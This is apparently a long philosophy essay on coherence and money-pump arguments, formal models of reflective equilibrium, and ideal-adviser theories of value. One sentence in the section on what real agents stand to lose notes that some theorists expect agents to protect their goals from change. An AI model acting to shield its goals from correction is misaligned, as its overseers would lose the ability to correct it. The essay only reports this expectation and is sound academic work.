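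Omohundro's claim is about what agents will actually do, so it matters how often the losses occur. He argued that markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself, he said, would look for every possible weakness and have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Whether an agent like Jay has an incentive to repair its circular preferences depends largely on that condition.

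### Sticking to a plan

Jay might escape by making a plan and keeping to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, which he called resolute choice. Jay would decide at the start to keep A, and would then refuse all three offers, including the swap to C that he would otherwise accept.

Jay first has to pick a job to plan for, but his preferences don't rank any job as best. One rule that Gustafsson considers for choosing within a circle would let Jay aim for A, B or C, but not for A if he has to pay £1 for it, because he prefers getting A for free to that option and to everything that option beats. Jay could then pick one of the three jobs at random and stick to it without repairing his preferences.

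Gustafsson asks what would make Jay refuse C when the third offer comes. If he acts against his preference, he is irrational at that moment, because the plan no longer serves anything he wants. If making the plan changed his preferences, he escaped by giving up his circular preferences, which is what he should do according to the argument. If making the plan left him unable to accept C, he had an extra option at the start, which was to bind himself, and in some cases the drawbacks of doing so would outweigh the benefits. He might instead care about keeping to his plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks this gives weight to a past decision that no longer serves a purpose.

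Carlsmith does not accept that it is always irrational to keep a commitment against a later preference. He cites Derek Parfit's case of a driver who will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if she will pay him once they reach town. In town she would rather keep her money, but if she were the kind of person who acted on that preference, he would have left her in the desert. This shows that keeping to a plan can be worthwhile, but the hitchhiker's plan saves her life for a small payment, while Jay's saves him £1 and requires him to turn down a job he prefers by more than £1.

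A plan also works only if Jay knows what offers are coming. Carlsmith imagines someone who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, learns that there is strawberry too, and pays to switch to vanilla. An agent with circular preferences will sometimes lose money through surprises like this. Carlsmith imagines such an agent estimating its losses and deciding that they are small compared with what it would have to give up to be consistent.

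### Gaps that cost nothing

Kay's preferences are incomplete rather than circular. She prefers seven days at the beach to six, but does not rank either against her painting course. If she has booked the seven days and is offered the course instead, she may accept, since she does not prefer the holiday to the course. If she is then offered six days at the beach in place of the course, she may accept again for the same reason, and she would then have lost a day for nothing.

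Nothing forces Kay to accept both offers. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley suggests that agents with gaps adopt a policy of never choosing an option they think is worse than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, once Kay has given up the seven days, she keeps the course and refuses the six days.

Thornley proves that the policy never makes such an agent act against its preferences if the agent has foresight and transitive preferences. Suppose the policy ruled out the six days, and Kay liked her only other option even less. Both options would then be worse than the seven days she had turned down. With foresight, she would have expected this and kept the seven days.

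Gustafsson has a more elaborate series for someone like Kay. Starting from her seven days, she gets four offers in turn: six days, five days, the course, and the same course for a higher fee. The series ends when she accepts one, and she does not rank either version of the course against any of the holidays. She reasons backwards:

- At the fourth offer she might take the expensive course, so at the third she should take the cheaper one as a precaution.
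- The second offer is therefore a choice between five days and the course. She has no preference, so she might take the five days.
- To avoid that risk, she accepts six days at the first offer, although she could have kept seven by refusing everything.

Thornley's policy also protects Kay from this series of offers. She will not take five days after refusing six, or the expensive course after refusing the cheaper one, so she doesn't need to take precautions. Gustafsson replies that such policies have no authority when the agent has to choose. By the fourth offer the cheaper course is no longer available, and he cannot see what would be irrational about taking the expensive one. He may be right, but this shows only that Kay could abandon the policy without being irrational, not that she will abandon it or that keeping it would make her worse off.

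The policy does not help Jay. When the recruiter offers him C, he has already refused B, which he prefers to C. Under the policy, he must therefore keep A, although he prefers C to A. Kay can keep her gap without losing anything, but Jay has to pay the recruiter or act against one of his preferences.

For about fifteen years, AI safety researchers had claimed that certain theorems prove that an agent risks needless losses unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. This means acting as if it gave every outcome a score and chose the action with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. Thornley's essay, whose title refers to this claim, goes through the theorems they cited and finds that none of them proves it. The most famous, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit this description if and only if they satisfy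 four axioms, but it does not deal with losses. Other results show that certain degrees of belief lead people to accept bets that are sure to lose, but these results place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem does concern needless losses, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Some readers defended the theorems in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*. One said that it defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and preferred a looser definition from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which covers any result showing that agents who avoid harming themselves in some particular way have some particular kind of coherence. On that definition, there are plenty of coherence theorems. Another said that critics need a more compelling case against completeness. Kay's example still shows that an agent can avoid needless losses without filling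 the gaps in its preferences.

Even Gustafsson does not find a true money pump for one of the four axioms, continuity. Someone violates it if she prefers two candy bars to one but would not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second. He shows that she would pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk, but she might well think that worth the money.

### What a real agent stands to lose

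Real agents can keep circular preferences for a long time, because running a money pump requires someone who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them, and has the right things to offer. Repairing the preferences would not protect the agent from fraud, threats or traders who know more than it does. A developer with limited time might therefore do better to teach an AI system about fraud than to check it for circular preferences.

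Some successful institutions have circular preferences. Suppose a company's board has three members. Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, from best to worst, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, although each member's own ranking is consistent. Companies facing fierce competition still make decisions by majority vote, presumably because circular preferences rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

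Intelligence may not remove inconsistency either. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has noted that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory. One possible reason is that a more intelligent agent notices more differences between outcomes, and so has more preferences to keep consistent. Checking them all also takes computing power, and is impractical for an agent that describes the world in much detail.

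A repair can also look bad to the agent considering it. Suppose Jay could edit his preferences to put A above C. He would then be willing to pay £1 to have A instead of C, which his present preferences rank as the worse job. Every repair in the table has a drawback of this kind, and similar reasoning leads some theorists to expect agents to protect their goals from change.

Defenders can retreat to a more modest claim, that competition and self-improvement push agents towards consistency without making them fully consistent. This seems right. An AI system that traded thousands of times a day with people who studied its behaviour would have a strong incentive to remove any circular preferences they could exploit. It would have much less incentive to remove circular preferences about, say, the size of future populations, which nobody can trade on.

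### Circles that are not really circles

It is sometimes hard to tell whether an agent has circular preferences. A person who pays to go from A to C to B and back to A may simply want A first, then C, then B, then A again. If outcomes can differ in such fine ways, any behaviour fits some consistent set of preferences, so requiring consistency rules out no behaviour.

Gustafsson answers that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only two options. Staying at home is cowardly if she does it to avoid the mountains, but not if she does it to avoid Rome. It is rational to care about cowardice, so staying at home counts as two different outcomes, and her preferences are not circular. This is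 a sensible answer, but it makes the argument depend on a view about what is worth caring about, as well as on the structure of her preferences.

Carlsmith describes a harder case, which he heard from the philosopher Johann Frick. A woman would rather have a moderately happy child than no child. She would rather have no child than have a very happy child who needed a very expensive operation. But if she had a moderately happy child and the operation was available, she would have a duty to pay for it, and so would prefer to. She pays to become pregnant, believing no operation exists. She then learns that it does exist and pays for it, thinking it is too late to call off the pregnancy. Finally she learns she is not pregnant yet, and pays to avoid becoming pregnant. She has paid three times to end up where she started, and it is not clear that she has been irrational at any point.

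A defender can say that having a child and refusing the operation is a different outcome from having a child when no operation exists, because only the first breaks a duty. Carlsmith worries that if defenders may redescribe cases whenever they need to, their principle has no content except when they want it to. Here the redescription seems fair, since the woman would surely mention the duty herself. Jay has no such explanation, because he knows the pay and the work in each job, and nothing about them changes as he moves.

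### An agent with nothing to lose

A money pump only works on an agent that has something it would rather not give up. Someone with unlimited money would not miss £3, and someone who would live forever might not mind the time it takes to drive to Chicago. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least a little of something to get the thing they prefer. This is probably true even of most people in a solved world, who would still have limited energy and might still care about winning a race or keeping a friend's trust.

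An agent with circular preferences could go round the circle forever. If Jay had unlimited time, he could spend a century in each job in turn, and he might look like someone who enjoys variety. Unlike such a person, who is happy with the arrangement, Jay would always think he should be in another job. One could call this a loss, but stopping would not help him, because he would prefer another job wherever he stopped. Repairing his preferences would leave him satisfied only by the standards of the new ones.

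Huemer used pairs of unrelated things to show that circular judgments about value lead to contradictory judgments about the pairs. His argument doesn't depend on anyone paying for anything, so it applies to an immortal billionaire as much as to Jay. Whether the billionaire has any reason to care depends on whether consistency matters apart from the losses it prevents.

### Reasons to be consistent that do not depend on loss

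Some philosophers think rationality simply requires consistency. John Broome treats its requirements as applying to combinations of attitudes. On this view, Jay is irrational if he holds all three preferences together, but he is not required to drop any particular one. Broome believes people have reason to do what rationality requires, but has admitted he cannot prove it.

Worsnip's idea that people tend to give up a clashing attitude once they are fully aware of the clash may not apply to circular preferences. Larry Temkin has studied such circles for decades and still takes seriously the idea of keeping them. It is hard to believe that someone who has written so much about them has never had all the judgments fully in view at once.

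Niko Kolodny doubts that people have any reason to be consistent as such. When someone's attitudes conflict, at least one attitude is usually a mistake given the reasons for and against it, and she should give it up on those grounds. If the work in job A is worth more than the extra pay in job C, Jay should stop preferring C to A, and he would have the same reason to stop even if his other preferences changed. If the merits of the jobs do not settle the matter, Kolodny thinks consistency would only make Jay's mind tidier.

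Some people might just like being consistent. Carlsmith finds this a weak basis for ethics, because the liking would be one preference among many, and it is hard to see why it should outweigh what someone feels about suffering or oppression. He also separates circular preferences from outright contradictions. Nora's position is that she will give everyone equal consideration and also give her friends special help. On any ordinary reading of those words, nobody can do both, and not caring about consistency wouldn't change that. Jay, by contrast, can act on his circular preferences. He can choose A over B, B over C and C over A whenever he has two options, and still do something when he has all three.

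In a second essay, *Seeing more whole* (2023), Carlsmith gives his own reason for looking for such conflicts. He imagines asking someone one question a day about the mere addition paradox. On Monday she says she prefers the larger population A+ to A, and on Tuesday that she prefers an enormous population of barely happy lizards to A+. On Wednesday she says she prefers A to the lizards, and on Thursday that she is not the sort of person who has circular preferences. Nobody takes any money from her, but her four answers can't all be true of anyone, so she is wrong about herself. If she recommends her views to others as a policy without drawbacks, she is recommending something nobody can follow.

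This gives people a reason to find their inconsistencies even when they have nothing to lose by keeping them. The reason is strongest for someone whose inconsistency stops her from doing what she is trying to do, such as someone who tries to treat everyone equally but favours her friends. It is weaker for someone who has noticed that her preferences are circular and is content with them, because she is no longer wrong about herself. Jay is between these two cases. If he is looking for the best job, he will never find it, because he will always judge some other job to be better.

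Carlsmith reports that when he considered all the paradox's claims together, he came to like the one about equality less, and none of them seemed obvious any more. Jay might have a similar experience if he asked why his preferences are circular. If he decides that he was wrong to ignore the smaller differences in pay, he will reverse two preferences, rank the jobs C, B, A, and settle into the dull job. If he decides that he gave the large salary too much weight, he will reverse only his preference for C over A and stay where he is.

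## A simulated agent that adjusts its principles and judgments until they agree

Jay has only three preferences, so he can imagine each repair and see how he feels about it. Nora cannot do this with her moral views, because she has hundreds and changing one affects others. Goodman and Rawls advised going back and forth between principles and judgments, but they did not say exactly which to revise when the two clash. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns their advice into rules that a computer can follow. Its simulated agent misses no implication of what it accepts, and it compares all its options at each step.

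Philosophers can use a program like this to check claims they had previously only argued about. For example, they can count how often an agent gets rid of its contradictions and how often two agents with different starting views end up agreeing.

### Commitments and theories

The model needs a fixed list of sentences about some topic, together with the negation of each one. Beisbart and colleagues call this list the sentence pool. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example with four sentences:

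- A judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
- A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

The last sentence implies the judgments about the judge and the push, and contradicts the judgment about diverting the trolley. The modeller sets these logical links at the start, and they never change.

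The agent's commitments are the sentences it accepts, and it need not have a view on every sentence. It cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but its commitments can contradict each other in less obvious ways, as Nora's do. Its theory is a set of principles chosen from the pool of sentences. The theory must be fully consistent, and its content is everything that follows from the principles, including the principles themselves.

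Freivogel's agent starts out committed to the three judgments about the judge, the diverted trolley and the push. It adopts the general principle as its theory and then decides that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Its original judgments did not contradict each other. It gave one up because a single principle covered the other two, and many people would say it gave up the wrong one.

### Scoring a set of views

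The agent tries to get the highest possible value of a score called Z, the achievement function:

Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

The three weights are never negative and add up to 1. Each of the other terms is a number no greater than 1.

Account measures how well the theory's content matches the commitments. The agent gets one penalty point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply. It gets 0.3 points for each sentence that the theory implies but the agent has no view on, which gives it a reason to accept what follows from its principles. If the penalties add up to *p* and the pool has *n* sentences, not counting negations, account is 1 − (*p*/*n*)².

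A theory is systematic if a lot follows from a few principles. With *k* principles and *m* sentences in the theory's content, its systematicity is 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*m*)². A theory with one principle therefore scores the maximum of 1, however little follows from it. A theory with no principles scores 0.

Faithfulness measures how well the agent has kept its original commitments. If it has dropped or reversed *q* of them, faithfulness is 1 − (*q*/*n*)². Adding new commitments does not lower faithfulness.

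Because the total penalty is squared, a small departure lowers the agent's score only slightly, but each further one lowers it by more. With a pool of seven sentences, the first full penalty point lowers the score for account by 1/49, and the second lowers it by another 3/49.

Z has no separate term for consistency. The agent has a reason to remove contradictions from its commitments only because its theory must be consistent, and a consistent theory cannot perfectly match contradictory commitments.

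### Taking turns

The agent revises its theory and its commitments in turn. It first holds its commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest Z. Because faithfulness depends only on the commitments, it doesn't affect this choice. The agent then holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. Systematicity doesn't affect this second choice. If several options tie, the agent keeps its current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one of them at random. It stops when a full round changes nothing.

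Beisbart and colleagues prove that Z never falls, since the agent can always leave things as they are. They also prove that the process always ends, since the agent changes something only when the change raises Z. It can therefore never return to an earlier state, and the number of possible states is finite. With seven sentences, each of which the agent can accept, reject or ignore, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments.

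Jay has no such guarantee. The simulated agent cannot cycle because a single number ranks all its possible states, whereas Jay's preferences rank no job above all the others. The proof therefore covers agents that can already compare whole sets of views consistently, even if the views themselves are inconsistent.

### One contradiction and one tie

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven sentences, s1 to s7. Sentence s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6. Sentence s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4, so s1 and s2 cannot both be true. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

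In case B, the agent starts with the commitments s2, s3, s4 and s5, which are inconsistent because s2 implies that s4 is false. The agent adopts s1 as its theory because s1 alone gives a Z of 0.982, while the best theory that includes s2 needs s3 as a second principle and gives only 0.963.

The agent then reconsiders its commitments. Keeping s2 would lower account by 1/49, which at a weight of 0.35 reduces Z by about 0.007. Reversing s2 would lower faithfulness by 1/49, which at a weight of 0.10 reduces Z by only about 0.002. So the agent rejects s2. It also accepts s1 and rejects s6, although it had no view on either before. Z rises to 0.998, and another round changes nothing.

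The agent gave up s2 and kept s4 because a single principle implies s3, s4 and s5. If Nora reasoned this way, whether she kept equality or partiality would depend largely on which explained more of her other moral judgments. How strongly she felt about each would not matter, because the model treats all commitments as equally firm. Beisbart and colleagues say that they left out different strengths to keep the model simple, and that one could easily add them.

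In case C, the agent starts with s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7. These are consistent, but none of them implies another, and no single principle covers them all.

| Step | Theory | Commitments afterwards | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a theory | s2, s3 | s3, s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.970 |
| Revise the commitments | s2, s3 | s2, s3, s5, s6, s7, not s1, not s4 | 0.987 |
| Revise the theory | s2 | s2, s3, s5, s6, s7, not s1, not s4 | 0.991 |
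| Revise the commitments | s2 | s2, s5, s6, s7, not s1, not s4 | 0.992 |

At the first step, a theory made up of s1 and s7 would have scored as well as the one the agent chose, so the agent picked between them at random. If it had picked s1 and s7, it would have ended with s1 as its only principle, accepting s3, s4 and s5 and rejecting s2 and s6. That state also has a Z of 0.992. The two end states agree about s5 and contradict each other about s1, s2, s4 and s6.

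This agent has no inconsistency to repair. It reverses one judgment and drops another to get a simpler theory, and which judgments it changes depends on chance. In case D, the agent gives up s7 only because its theory does not imply s7, even though s7 contradicts nothing else it believes.

The agent can also miss the best state, because it never changes its theory and its commitments at the same time. Changing either one alone might lower Z even where changing both would raise it. Beisbart and colleagues ran the example from 500 random sets of starting commitments, and 95 per cent of the end points had the highest Z possible. When they used the four original sets and varied the weights at random 500 times, 88 per cent of the end points did.

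They call an equilibrium "full" only if it has the highest possible Z and its commitments match the theory's content exactly. Of the end points with the highest possible Z, 75 per cent met this standard in the first experiment and 65 per cent in the other. In the rest, the agent still held commitments that its theory did not explain, or had no view on some of the theory's consequences.

### Whether different agents end up agreeing

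Freivogel used the model to test the complaint that reflective equilibrium leaves people disagreeing as much as before. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical links among seven sentences and gave each set two agents with random starting commitments, making 26,000 setups. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, which had been good at producing full equilibria in an earlier search. Freivogel counted only agents that reached a full equilibrium, because disagreement among the others would be weak evidence against the method.

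Of the 26,000 setups, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. In 10,440 of these, or 77 per cent, the agent reached the same full equilibrium however it broke ties. In the other 23 per cent, the same agent with the same starting values could end up with different final values, as in case C.

Two agents agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had exactly one possible full equilibrium, and only 648 of these pairs (27 per cent) reached the same one. Real disagreements would offer more room for divergence. Freivogel mentions a detailed application of reflective equilibrium to a principle of precaution, which involved more than a hundred sentences. That many sentences allow over 3¹⁰⁰ possible sets of commitments, or about 5 followed by 47 zeros. Even an agent far more capable than any human could not compare them all one by one.

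Complete agreement is a demanding test, so Freivogel also checked whether pairs of agents had compatible views, meaning that someone could accept both sets of commitments without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. Some of this increase came from agents resolving their own contradictions rather than moving closer to each other, because a set of commitments that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with every other set.

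After reflection, 17 per cent of the pairs of agents that started out compatible had become incompatible. This happens when any theory that covers both agents' judgments would be too unwieldy. Each agent picks a simpler theory, and the two theories contradict each other.

Freivogel thinks the demand for systematic theories brings agents closer together. With weights of 0.55 for systematicity and 0.35 for account, as in the original model, 57 per cent of pairs ended up compatible, although more of them (18 per cent) were compatible to begin with. Freivogel's explanation is plausible, because two agents who both insist on simple theories have fewer theories to choose from. But this would make them agree more often even if simple theories were no more likely to be correct.

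Some critics say that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of logical links and, for each, started an agent from every one of the 2,186 possible non-empty sets of commitments. For a typical set of links, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only about 22 different equilibria between them. The process therefore rules out most combinations of views, but it does not rule out any single view. For every sentence in all 30 sets, some full equilibrium included the sentence and another included its negation. The equilibria reached from a single starting point varied this much in only 8 of 30,879 cases.

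### Meeting cases one at a time

The agents in these simulations can survey the whole sentence pool at once, whereas people usually meet moral cases one after another. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) model agents who also meet cases one at a time. Each case is a row of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which sets how far another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. For example, a principle centred on YYYY with a tolerance of a quarter covers that case and the four cases that differ from it in one feature.

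The agent has an intuition that it should accept or reject some cases. If an intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can suppress the intuition, move the centre of the principle, change the tolerance, or set the case aside for later. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the rules so that every agent eventually sorts all the cases and has a principle that fits its verdicts.

The simulation used groups of ten agents that did not communicate. When the agents started with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. When they all started with the same principle, they still tended to diverge, and they diverged more if they had more intuitions. An agent has to make a choice whenever an intuition conflicts with a principle, and its early choices affect later ones. Even agents with the same principle, the same intuitions and the same order of cases could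 end up disagreeing. The groups converged well only when the agents shared a starting principle, the order of cases, the proportion of cases with intuitions, a preferred way of resolving conflicts, and a ranking of which features mattered most.

The model may exaggerate the divergence because an agent can never reopen a case it has decided, so it is stuck with the consequences of its early choices. Baumgaertner and Lassiter included this rule to ensure that each agent would finish. A person who noticed that an early verdict had led her to an odd conclusion could change the verdict, though she might then never finish.

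*Reflective equilibrium: conception, formalization, application* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a later model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter in which agents tell others in their network how they have classified each case. The others treat these verdicts as precedents, especially when their own intuition and principle conflict. Groups with more connections were more likely to settle on the same principle. This is encouraging for those who hope for moral agreement, but bad precedents could presumably spread the same way.

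Brun and colleagues also report Richard Lohse's work on how citizens with different religious and moral doctrines could come to share a conception of justice, a question from Rawls's later philosophy. Lohse's simulated citizens could not consider every theory at once and had to revise their views piecemeal. As Rawls had suspected, they were more likely to agree on a conception of justice if more of their doctrines implied it. Lohse also found signs that agreement might come about in another way.

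### When contradictions remain

An agent that follows the rules perfectly can still end with inconsistent commitments. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran 576,000 setups with four versions of the model and 36 combinations of weights. About 55 per cent of the random starting commitments were consistent. In the original version, 96 per cent of the end points reached from consistent commitments were also consistent, compared with only 46 per cent of those reached from inconsistent commitments (chapter *Consistency*).

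The 46 per cent is an average over all the weights, including many that give faithfulness a large share, so it does not measure how often a sensible agent would fail. The results for particular weights are more informative. In one version of the model, Freivogel and Cacean removed the squares from the formulas, so that every penalty point counts the same. An agent of this kind always removes its contradictions if account has more weight than faithfulness, and never does if account has less.

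The proof in *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants* compares the two penalties sentence by sentence. If a commitment clashes with the theory, giving it up removes one penalty point from the account term and adds at most one to the faithfulness term, so the term with the larger weight decides every clash the same way.

The original model can also leave a contradiction in place. Suppose the agent in case B had a weight of 0.10 for account and 0.35 for faithfulness, instead of the other way round. It would still adopt s1 as its theory, but the penalty for reversing s2 would be about 0.007 and the penalty for keeping it about 0.002. The agent would therefore keep s2 alongside s1 and s4, both of which contradict it, and further rounds of revision would not change this.

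With the squares, an agent may also compromise. Suppose a theory in a pool of seven sentences contradicts three of the agent's starting commitments and fits everything else it accepts. At the original weights, giving up all three would carry a penalty of 0.10 × 9/49, or about 0.018. Giving up two and keeping one would carry a penalty of 0.10 × 4/49 plus 0.35 × 1/49, or about 0.015. So while the agent holds that theory fixed, it does better to keep one of the contradictions. In their *Introduction*, Freivogel and Cacean call the squares unmotivated, so it is hard to see reflection itself as a reason for this compromise.

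Beisbart and colleagues could reply that such an agent is not in reflective equilibrium, because their definition requires the theory and commitments to be consistent with each other. The definition is reasonable, but it gives the agent no reason to change its theory or commitments, since an agent that cared only about Z would not care whether its state counted as reflective equilibrium. To make consistency compulsory, the modeller has to add it to the rules, for example by forbidding inconsistent commitments at every step.

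The result also bears on Worsnip's idea that full awareness of a clash pushes people to resolve it. The simulated agent takes every logical link into account, but whether it gives anything up depends on its weights. Worsnip could fairly answer that a program has no awareness, and that a person who saw the clash as clearly would find it hard to go on believing both sentences. But someone might accept that two of her convictions conflict and still prefer living with the conflict to giving up either one. The model's weights crudely represent that preference.

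### The charge of conservatism

Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium seems to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". If people need only make their views fit together, someone who starts with immoral views may end up with a more consistent version of them.

In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) reply that the method does not tell people to change their views as little as possible. People need to keep only enough of their original views to avoid changing the subject. For instance, a theory that denied that promises have any moral force would hardly be a theory of promises. Beyond that, the search for simple, wide-ranging principles may force large revisions, and so may background theories. Someone who believes a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails could find a principle that fits her belief,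 but she would have to give up the belief if she accepted probability theory.

The model gives some support to this reply. How conservative the agent is depends on the weight given to faithfulness, which can be small but cannot sensibly be zero. Freivogel and Cacean point out that with no weight on faithfulness, any single principle together with its consequences is a best possible state. The agent could then discard all its moral views, pick one sentence at random, accept whatever followed from it, and get a perfect score.

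Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, compared the model with two deliberately conservative procedures across 11,250 setups. One keeps the starting commitments if they are consistent, and otherwise drops one at random. The other finds the smallest set of axioms behind the starting commitments and accepts exactly what follows from them. Freivogel tried two combinations of weights. With the one that gave a lot of weight to account and systematicity, the model moved further from its starting point than the axiom procedure and left fewer inconsistencies than the random-drop procedure. With the other combination, it did worse on both measures.

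So an agent can avoid conservatism with the right weights, but somebody has to choose them. A person attached to her prejudices could give faithfulness a high weight and still follow the rules correctly. Beisbart and colleagues discuss whether the method should fix the weights, whether they should vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose her own, but leave the question open. If each person may choose her own, Brandt's complaint is hard to answer, because the method would then be as conservative as the person using it.

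Low faithfulness is a drawback in itself. The agent in the trolley example gave up a judgment that many people find compelling, and the agent in case D gave up one that did no harm. These losses would be easier to accept if there were good reason to think that correct moral principles are few and simple. Beisbart and Brun answer that the process aims at understanding a subject through a theory, and that some virtues of theories are valuable in themselves, whether or not they lead to truth. This is a fair reason for a philosopher to want a simple theory, but a weaker reason for a bystander to act on one by letting five workmen die.

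The model also measures simplicity by counting principles, however complicated each one is. Nora's compromise of equality in public roles and partiality at home counts as one principle if the pool includes it as a single sentence, and as two if the pool has a separate sentence for each half. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles out of the pool, but then the person who draws up the pool partly decides what Nora will end up believing.

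Background theories can correct a prejudice that rests on a factual mistake, but they may have no effect on values that don't rest on one. This is why philosophers also worry about coherent people with repugnant aims.

### The charge of indeterminacy

Critics since the early 1970s have objected that if reflection can lead to opposite conclusions, it gives nobody a good reason to accept either. The simulations confirm that reflection can lead to opposite conclusions. Agents may reach different conclusions because they weigh simplicity or faithfulness differently, start with different commitments, or resolve ties differently.

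Beisbart and Brun reply that a belief can be justified without being true. Most theories of justification allow that two people with different evidence can each be justified in believing things that cannot both be true. When the same starting point leads to two equally good outcomes, Beisbart and Brun compare the outcomes to rival accounts of quantum mechanics. Each account does better than its rivals by some scientific standards and worse by others, and nobody thinks physicists should therefore abandon those standards.

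They add that when someone learns that another careful person has reached a different equilibrium, she has a new reason to reconsider her own. Folke Tersman goes further in a paper that Brun and colleagues summarise, arguing that if equally competent people dispute a moral judgment, it should not count as a considered judgment and so should not enter the process. This would remove many sources of disagreement, but it would also leave each person with fewer judgments to test principles against, and Tersman admits that this makes ties more likely.

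These replies work as a defence of reflective equilibrium as a theory of justification. They are less helpful to someone who wants to know what a particular person would value if her views were made coherent. The agent in case C has two best states, and nothing in its starting values favours either. The seemingly more modest option of keeping only s5, which both states share, and suspending judgment about everything else would lower the agent's Z from 0.992 to 0.967, because it would have to drop four of its original five commitments. By its own standard, the agent does better to pick one of the two states at random.

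The choice could matter a great deal in practice. If s4 is the judgment that doctors may withhold a painful diagnosis and s6 is the judgment that patients may always see their records, an agent that begins with both will end up rejecting one. Two copies of the agent, with the same values and reasoning ability, could then give a hospital opposite advice, and each could show that no other set of views would have scored higher.

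A new fact might break such a tie. Manuel Cordes, whose work Brun and colleagues also describe, argues that a principle matches a judgment about a case only given certain beliefs about the facts, so learning something new can upset an equilibrium. His example is the rule in British law against trying someone twice for the same crime. DNA testing changed people's judgments about particular cases, and the new judgments clashed with the rule. This never happens to the simulated agents, because they know all the logical links from the start and learn nothing else about the world.

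## The fully informed adviser: what a person would want after correcting every error

Philosophers have also imagined a more idealised version of a person, who knows every relevant fact, vividly grasps what each option would be like, and reasons perfectly. They call this version her ideal adviser. Many theories hold that what is good for the actual person, or what she has reason to do, is whatever her adviser would want for her.

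An adviser can correct a person without relying on any standard outside her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. The marriage would be bad for her, and she would not want it if she knew more. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that starting from the person's own motivations is appealing because, if her good had no connection with them, it would be unclear why she should care about it.

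### Five kinds of adviser

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no special attachment to anyone, and is calm and consistent but otherwise a normal human. On his account, an act is right if any such observer would approve of it. The observer is no particular person, so his judgement of Nora's piano lessons does not depend on who asks. He does not love her son, though he might still approve of parents who favour their own children.

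Richard Brandt, who complained that reflective equilibrium reshuffles prejudices, wanted a test that relied on facts rather than moral intuitions. He proposed a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly reminds herself of the relevant facts at times when they could affect her desires. Brandt counted the desires that survive this process as rational. Someone who has feared dogs since one bit her as a child might lose the fear after enough reminders that most dogs are harmless. But a desire that no fact could change would pass the test, however strange it was.

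Peter Railton's adviser considers what he would want his actual self to want. In one of Railton's examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

Taking an ideal self's advice is different from copying what that self does. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, imagines someone who wants only pleasure and is choosing between an apple and a chocolate. Suppose the apple would bring her 10 units of pleasure in the long run and the chocolate 7. Her ideal self eats the apple. The actual woman can resist the chocolate only by pinching herself hard, which reduces her pleasure by 5 units, so her ideal self would advise her to eat the chocolate.

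David Lewis required less information of his idealised person, who only has to imagine an option fully and accurately. The test is whether she would then want to want it. On this view, a smoker who craves cigarettes but would rather be free of the craving does not value smoking.

The fifth version is Michael Smith's fully rational agent, whose desires form a coherent whole that every other fully rational agent would share. The choice between versions matters to someone like Nora, who has extra concern for her son. Brandt would let her keep that concern if she still had it after considering the facts, Lewis would ask whether she wants to have it, and Smith would ask whether every fully rational agent in her position would want her to act on it.

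### How Smith expected everyone to agree

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, sets out the conditions for full rationality in Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. Together with Smith's own later summary, they suggest the following process:

1. The agent gives up her false beliefs and acquires all the relevant true ones.
2. She imagines her options vividly, without depression or apathy distorting her view, and comes to want some new things.
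3. She looks for general desires that would unify her particular ones, and adds any that make the whole set more coherent.
4. She drops desires that do not fit the new set.
5. She considers other people's arguments about what is desirable. When an argument changes her mind, her desires change too, because it is incoherent to judge something desirable and have no desire for it.

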